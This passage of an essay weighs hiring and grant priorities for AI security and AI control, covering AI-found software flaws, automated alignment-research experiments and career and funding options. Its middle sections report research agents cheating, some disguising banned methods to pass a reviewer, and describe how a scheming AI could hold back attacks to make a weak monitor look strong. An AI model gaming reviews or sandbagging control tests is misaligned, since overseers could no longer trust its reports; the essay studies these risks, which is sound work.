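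Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company and about 50 partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Anthropic expected more patches soon because many reports were recent, and it thought it had missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

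The security writer Bruce Schneier distrusts these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. But the evidence for a surge in reports doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

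People have to assess all these reports. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70 a month. Only 43 of just over 400 reports in the past year led to a published vulnerability, according to the project in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Showing that a flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a dangerous one. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same problem at curl, a data-transfer tool that Stenberg leads. Each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick.

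A tool that saves time can still increase the workload. Suppose a team finds 20 flaws a month, and spends ten hours finding each one and five hours checking and fixing it, for a total of 300 hours. An AI then finds 400 flaws a month by itself, and the team needs 2,000 hours to check and fix them. Even if AI also cuts that work to one hour per flaw, the team needs 400 hours, a third more than before.

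The extra work could shrink once engineers have cleared the old flaws. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help its 3,000 existing staff with patching (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*), and its chief executive expects the need to be temporary (TechRadar, *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the number of patches has peaked. AI is also taking over some of the repairs. Anthropic says its customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an AI security tool, partly because companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. However, Mozilla found that each better model improved its whole process, so a future model may find flaws that Mythos missed.

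Attackers can use AI too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves defenders less time to release a patch. But rushing a patch is also risky. Hendrix and Faler link November's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration to rushed patching.

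Much of this new demand is for routine patching, which is quite different from protecting model weights against a state. But Bank of America's contractors alone outnumber the roughly 50 FTEs in catastrophe-focused AI security by 20 to one, and AI companies might also want the experienced engineers who manage such an effort. Better AI also gives a criminal gang some abilities that once required a much larger team, so a company may need stronger defences to stay at the same RAND level.

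### Security work that better code doesn't replace

An AI company with flawless software would still need people to control who enters its data centres and to inspect the equipment that arrives. AI can review camera footage and delivery records, but someone on site has to open a suspicious server or stop an intruder.

Vetting staff is similar. An AI could search a candidate's public records in minutes, but an investigator may have to win the trust of a former colleague before learning that the candidate is under pressure from a foreign government. Vetting matters a great deal for protecting research secrets, since experts rank spying through personal contact as the main threat to them.

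Security staff also have to persuade people to accept rules that slow them down, and AI can't give them the authority to impose those rules. Suppose an AI studies a company's access logs and drafts a policy that lets only 20 of the 200 people who can read the model weights keep that access. The other 180 will find some of their work harder, and a few will have good reasons for an exception. The head of security still has to hear those reasons, win over the research managers and take the blame if a deadline slips.

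AI may eventually take over more of these jobs, but they depend on physical access, trust and authority, so a model that is better at programming won't necessarily be better at them.

### AI researchers against human researchers

A shortage of people has been the limit on progress in safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions for alignment research than researchers to pursue them.

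Two recent experiments tested whether AI agents could help. Both concern alignment, but they are the closest available evidence for control. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the larger of the two, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours and could learn from the other agents' results.

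The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the model's scores on several tests at once without significantly harming its general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never saw.

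Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the behaviours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also overstates how well the agents did. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they accept that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. The result does show that agents can search through many ideas quickly when a computer can score the results.

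An earlier experiment shows that such results can fail to carry over to production systems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method this way, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail in general.

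In a later test by Chen and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

Some control research also has a clear score, such as the share of harmful actions a monitor catches. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could search for better control methods in the same way. For that kind of work, AI could soon do much of what a junior researcher does now.

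### When the researcher may be the threat

Suppose a company asks an AI to test a monitor by trying to get harmful actions past it, and the monitor catches 95% of them. The monitor may be very good, or the AI may have held back its best attempts. A human tester usually wants to find weaknesses, but a scheming AI would benefit if the company trusted a weak monitor.

This makes automation riskier in control than in ordinary bug-hunting. An engineer can check an AI's report of a flaw in Firefox by running the AI's test and seeing whether the browser crashes, but there is no similar test to run when an AI reports that no attack worked.

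Chen and colleagues found that the agents in the August experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised banned methods to get them past a reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating they caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the judge that confirmed suspected cases. This check would offer little protection if Opus 4.8 were scheming.

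Even an AI that isn't scheming could mislead a company. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research depends on judgements that people are bad at checking. Researchers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must decide how much to infer from them. Training an AI to please human reviewers also leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

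The researchers then have to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose five studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.001%. If all five rely on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more errors than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

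A company could give the work to an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust. Sonnet 5's progress with Opus 4.8 is mildly encouraging, though the two models were close in ability. AI can also help test ways of catching dishonest AI, as *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes. People still have to decide whether those tests are good enough, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that people also make systematic errors on such questions, so human approval doesn't guarantee that a safety assessment is correct.

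### Which skills become scarcer

People who mainly run routine experiments or search code for common flaws are becoming less valuable as hires. In its 23 interviews, MATS Research heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to grow. These are forecasts, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

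In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. When a problem already has good tests, an experienced person may therefore add little by telling the agents where to begin. They could add more by designing the tests and deciding whether a high score means anything.

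Checking matters more as AI gets cheaper, as the costs in that experiment illustrate. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960. If, for illustration, a researcher spent two hours checking each method, checking 150 methods would cost $45,000. Checking only the best three would cost $900, almost as much as running the agents.

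Checking AI agents' work makes the shortage of senior supervisors worse, because it takes time they could use to train people who would later share the checking. A beginner can now use agents to run experiments that once needed a team, which may speed up learning, but only if someone experienced points out the mistakes.

The spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring found very few programmes that prepare people for AI security. It concluded that starting more would probably be valuable, depending on how cybersecurity work changes after Mythos, and called for a good forecast of that change. Someone who starts a two-year course in December 2026 would finish in late 2028, during the period when MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall. A course on finding common software flaws is the most exposed to that change, while training in secure design, hardware or incident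 response should hold its value for longer.

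## Which hires and which grants add most?

An experienced security engineer will usually add more to AI security work than to AI control research, while a senior researcher who can supervise others will usually add more to control. For machine-learning engineers, the better field depends on what they have built, and for students it depends mainly on who will teach them. Donors do the most good by paying for supervisors in control, which has more willing beginners than it can train, and for new places to work in security, where experienced engineers have few options outside the AI companies.

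### An experienced security engineer

80,000 Hours and Chaver tell these engineers to start applying now, and 80,000 Hours thinks they may get an offer sooner than they expect. Security gains more from them because they already have the skills that take longest to acquire and can learn on the job how AI companies train and run models.

Chaver advises people to choose a problem that fits their background. She hopes someone with hardware experience will work on protecting data centre equipment instead of writing new monitoring software. She considers policy research groups such as RAND the most mature employers outside the AI companies. Several of these groups can take on more people, provided the recruits understand security and can write for policymakers.

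The value of taking a job also depends on who would have taken it otherwise. Suppose an AI company has 20 qualified applicants for a job protecting office laptops, and one engineer would do it 10% better than the runner-up. By accepting, she adds about a tenth of a person's work. If she instead joins a small group designing SL5 data centres that would otherwise have left the post empty for a year, she adds a full year of work. Asking each employer how long the post has been open can help a candidate estimate this difference.

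Control work is the better choice if her only security offers are like the laptop job and a control team needs someone to build permissions and monitoring for AI agents. Work on rogue deployments would suit an engineer who likes incident response, and Chaver found at most five people doing it.

### A machine-learning engineer

An engineer who trains or fine-tunes language models will usually add more to control than to security. She can already build a monitor, but has to learn to test it against an opponent trying to beat it. 80,000 Hours suggests working at nonprofits such as Redwood and Palisade, the AI Security Institute, academic groups such as Oxford's Witt Lab, or companies that sell control products, such as Watcher.

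Other machine-learning engineers keep large computing clusters running. They would probably add more to security than to control, because they know where copies of a model's weights sit during training and what staff do when a machine fails. Chaver lists people with deep experience of AI infrastructure and hardware among the hires that security most lacks.

Either kind of engineer who already works at an AI company should ask about a transfer first, because transferring avoids most of the hiring delay. The advice to choose control would change if the job were building a monitoring product that customers already want, because someone else would probably build it soon.

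### A senior researcher who can supervise

Control research would gain most from hiring people who can supervise, because each new supervisor also makes room for at least one junior researcher. Similarly, 80,000 Hours values management experience because AI security as a whole has far more junior people than senior ones. A researcher from another part of machine learning would need to learn which threats control researchers worry about and what the field has already tried. I would guess this takes a few months, including a small project.

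Moving a supervisor between safety fields may only move the shortage. Suppose an alignment supervisor leads four junior researchers and nobody can replace her. If she moves to control, that field gains her and perhaps one junior, while alignment loses her and four training places. The case for moving is much stronger for a professor or an industry manager who isn't training safety researchers now.

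Security may suit a senior researcher better if she works on formal verification, mathematically proving that a system does what its specification requires. Chaver thinks this is a promising way to reach very high standards of security. She also wants academic security researchers, though she warns that their work isn't always easy to fit into products that companies will adopt. A researcher who dislikes managing people has no special reason to prefer control.

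### A student

Students add little to either field at first, so they should compare what they would learn in each. 80,000 Hours recommends quickly becoming an expert in a narrow topic, such as one hardware verification method or one control technique. It suggests the MATS, Astra and SPAR fellowships, or working with a leading academic such as Dawn Song or Florian Tramèr.

Fellowships are an easier way into control than into security because most train researchers and very few train security specialists. A student with an offer from a good control mentor should normally take it. A student without such an offer could take an ordinary security job at a large cloud company, which pays a salary and teaches skills that other employers also want. That is a good plan for someone who expects powerful AI in ten years, but a poor one if they expect it in two.

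### What each kind of grant buys

| Grant | Shortage it relieves | When the money fails |
|---|---|---|
| Salary for a specific post | Money | Nobody suitable applies, or the recruit leaves an equally useful job |
| Retraining an experienced professional | Skills | No employer has a post for them, or they would have moved anyway |
| Supervisors and research managers | Places for junior people | Nobody senior is willing to teach |
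| A new research and development organisation | Places to do work that AI companies neglect | No founder comes forward, or companies can't use the results |

Funding a salary adds most when a group has already found someone it can't afford to hire. It adds much less if the group still has to spend a year searching, or if it hires from another safety organisation that then has to find a replacement.

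The best-known calls for projects have closed. In January 2026, Chaver pointed people with a substantial project to Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance, which covered cybersecurity for model weights. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* lists that call as closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient moved staff towards looking for gaps itself and hadn't decided when to open another call. It typically started new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year. At an illustrative $300,000 per person, the top of that range would fund six people.

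Control researchers had a better funding opportunity in 2025. The *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Tests of control measures were among its priority topics, and grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million, but the call closed in April 2025. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also covers the security of frontier AI systems, but by October 2025 Foresight planned to fund only a few exceptional projects. A team with a good idea may now have to approach funders directly.

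Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes grants that individuals can use for study, unpaid internships or time to explore a new career. In July 2026 the programme was open with no closing date. Its examples of suitable applicants include a software engineer who needs three months to earn security certifications and a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to investigate careers in AI safety. People in any country can apply, and Coefficient aims to reply within six weeks. It may turn down applicants who can get equivalent support elsewhere, which reduces the risk of paying for a move that would have happened anyway.

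One recipient, Alexandra Souly, left a software engineering job at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning. She later joined the AI Security Institute, where she tests models and their safeguards. Another, Bryce Cai, planned to study topics that included control, but took an internship at a biosecurity organisation and stayed. He estimates that without the grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later. Coefficient chose these cases, so they are weak evidence of what the grants usually achieve. Cai's case does show that money meant for control research can end up training someone for another field.

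Security professionals may not need to leave their jobs to retrain. Chaver recommends career advice from Heron, which specialises in information security. According to its listing, the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month remote programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals, who work 8 to 30 hours a week on a research project with expert advice. The fellowship pays $1,000 to $2,000 for each completed stage and doesn't require experience with AI. Applications closed on 27 December 2025, but anyone interested could ask Heron about another round. MATS and SPAR offer places in AI control, but these suit people who want to do research.

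A donor can increase supervision by paying for part of a senior researcher's time, or for a research manager who takes over routine guidance. Suppose a research manager costs $300,000 a year and allows four senior researchers to supervise one more junior each. The field gains four places, although somebody still has to pay the juniors. The same money spent on stipends would support about three trainees for a year, but they would have nobody to supervise them.

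Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers training and mentorship programmes. Coefficient thinks programmes on information security for frontier models may be relatively neglected, and suggests an online course for software engineers who want to enter that field. Applications were open in August 2026 with no closing date, and Coefficient expects to make most decisions within three months.

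**New organisations.** Chaver suggests three forms for the missing groups that would turn security proposals into usable technology. A nonprofit could develop technology for anyone to use, as the Lean FRO does. A consultancy such as Amodo Design could build prototypes to a client's specification, which would show policymakers what is possible. A startup such as Irregular could sell a finished product. In each case, the founders need people who know how AI companies work, or they may build something that no company can install.

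Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is meant to find such founders. It pays individuals or teams of up to three for six months to two years while they study a problem and plan an organisation, matching their current salaries up to a cap. Coefficient hopes they will propose projects that could grow to $10 million or more. The first cohort is working on AI security, including control and rogue deployments. Coefficient was inviting applications in June 2026 and gave no deadline, so applicants should check whether places remain. Acceptance doesn't guarantee a later grant. Coefficient also counts it as a success if a participant starts a team inside an existing organisation or finds a useful job.

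For security, I would first fund a new organisation with a capable founder, because it gives experienced engineers a place to do work that AI companies postpone. For control, I would first fund supervision. In both fields, I would put stipends for more beginners last, unless a supervisor is ready to take those beginners on.

### What a useful year costs

The example below compares a donor's cost for two people, assuming powerful AI arrives in 48 months. A useful year is a year of productive work before then, even if some projects don't finish in time.

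The control researcher's stipend is set at $2,100 a week, which is what Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports for Anthropic's fellows. That figure is second-hand and may be out of date. All the other inputs are assumptions, including that the engineer receives her previous salary during training, as she might in the Navigators programme.

| | Retrained security engineer | New control researcher |
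|---|---|---|
| Training (assumed) | 3 months | 12 months |
| Pay during training | $50,000 (assumed salary of $200,000) | $109,200 ($2,100 a week) |
| Supervision, at 10% of a $300,000 post (assumed) | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| Chance of taking a job in the field (assumed) | 60% | 60% |
| Training cost per person who takes a job | $96,000 | $232,000 |
| Time from grant to useful work (assumed) | 9 months | 24 months |
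| Useful years | 3.25 | 2 |
| Training cost per useful year | $29,000 | $116,000 |
| Total cost per useful year, including employment | $353,000 | $454,000 |

Training costs more per person who takes a job than per trainee because the donor also pays for the 40% who go elsewhere. The last row adds the cost of employment, assuming $300,000 a year plus three extra months at the same rate while each person settles in.

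A donor who pays only for training, and leaves salaries to employers, gets almost four times as many useful years per dollar from the security engineer as from the control researcher. Including employment costs cuts that advantage to 1.3 to 1. If the two fields are equally valuable, control's smaller headcount gives it a 1.25 to 1 lead, which roughly cancels the security engineer's remaining advantage.

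The result depends heavily on how much time there is to prepare. With ten years, the total costs are close, at $318,000 and $338,000 per useful year. With 18 months, the engineer costs about $528,000 per useful year, and the control researcher finishes training too late to do useful work.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. If only 30% of the engineers took a job in AI security, the engineer's cost per useful year would rise to $382,000, still below the control researcher's. But if the control researcher's fellowship projects were worth half a year of useful work, her cost would fall to about $363,000, almost the same as the engineer's.

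Retraining looks much more expensive if the person would have changed careers anyway. If the grant brings each move forward by six months, in line with Cai's "several months", the donor's training money buys half a useful year per successful recruit, at $192,000 per extra year for the engineer and $464,000 for the control researcher. Before approving either grant, a donor should ask what the applicant would do without it.

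### The shortage of grantmakers

Few people evaluate AI safety grants. One 2026 estimate puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60, with hundreds of millions of dollars a year to direct. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money entering the field might take years to reach anyone because so few people can evaluate grants well enough to direct it.

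Grantmaking by Open Philanthropy's technical safety team has grown quickly. *New roles on my team*, an older recruitment post from the organization, says the team recommended about $25 million in grants in a year and could easily have doubled that with more staff. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

Hiring more grantmakers is difficult. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient extended a deadline to 24 May 2026 because too few people had applied. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Julian Hazell, who wrote an earlier version of the argument, why hiring was a problem when so many bright young people want such jobs. Hazell answered that the shortage was of relatively senior people who focus on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years' experience. Many of these people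 could instead supervise control researchers or run security teams. 80,000 Hours sets a lower bar and says applicants need to understand the issues but don't need grantmaking experience. MATS offers places for junior grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team.

The people who describe this shortage have a stake in it. Several are grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. One sceptic compared an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety with about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each, and wondered whether 50 was too few. A grantmaker replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Nobody has published that number for security or control.

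If a grantmaker directs $10 million a year and each specialist costs $300,000 a year, the money could employ 33 people. A year's delay would lose 33 person-years of work, but only if 33 suitable people were ready to start. In fields with 40 or 50 full-time staff, there may not be that many.

Grantmakers can relieve part of that shortage by looking for people as well as reading applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* accepts that founders are scarce too, but reports that much of Coefficient's success with large new organisations came from finding capable founders outside its usual networks. In security, grantmakers could visit cloud companies and government agencies to find engineers who have never thought of starting an organisation. A small donor who already knows such an engineer, or knows a control researcher who can't afford to pay a trainee, can fund the work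 without waiting for a foundation.
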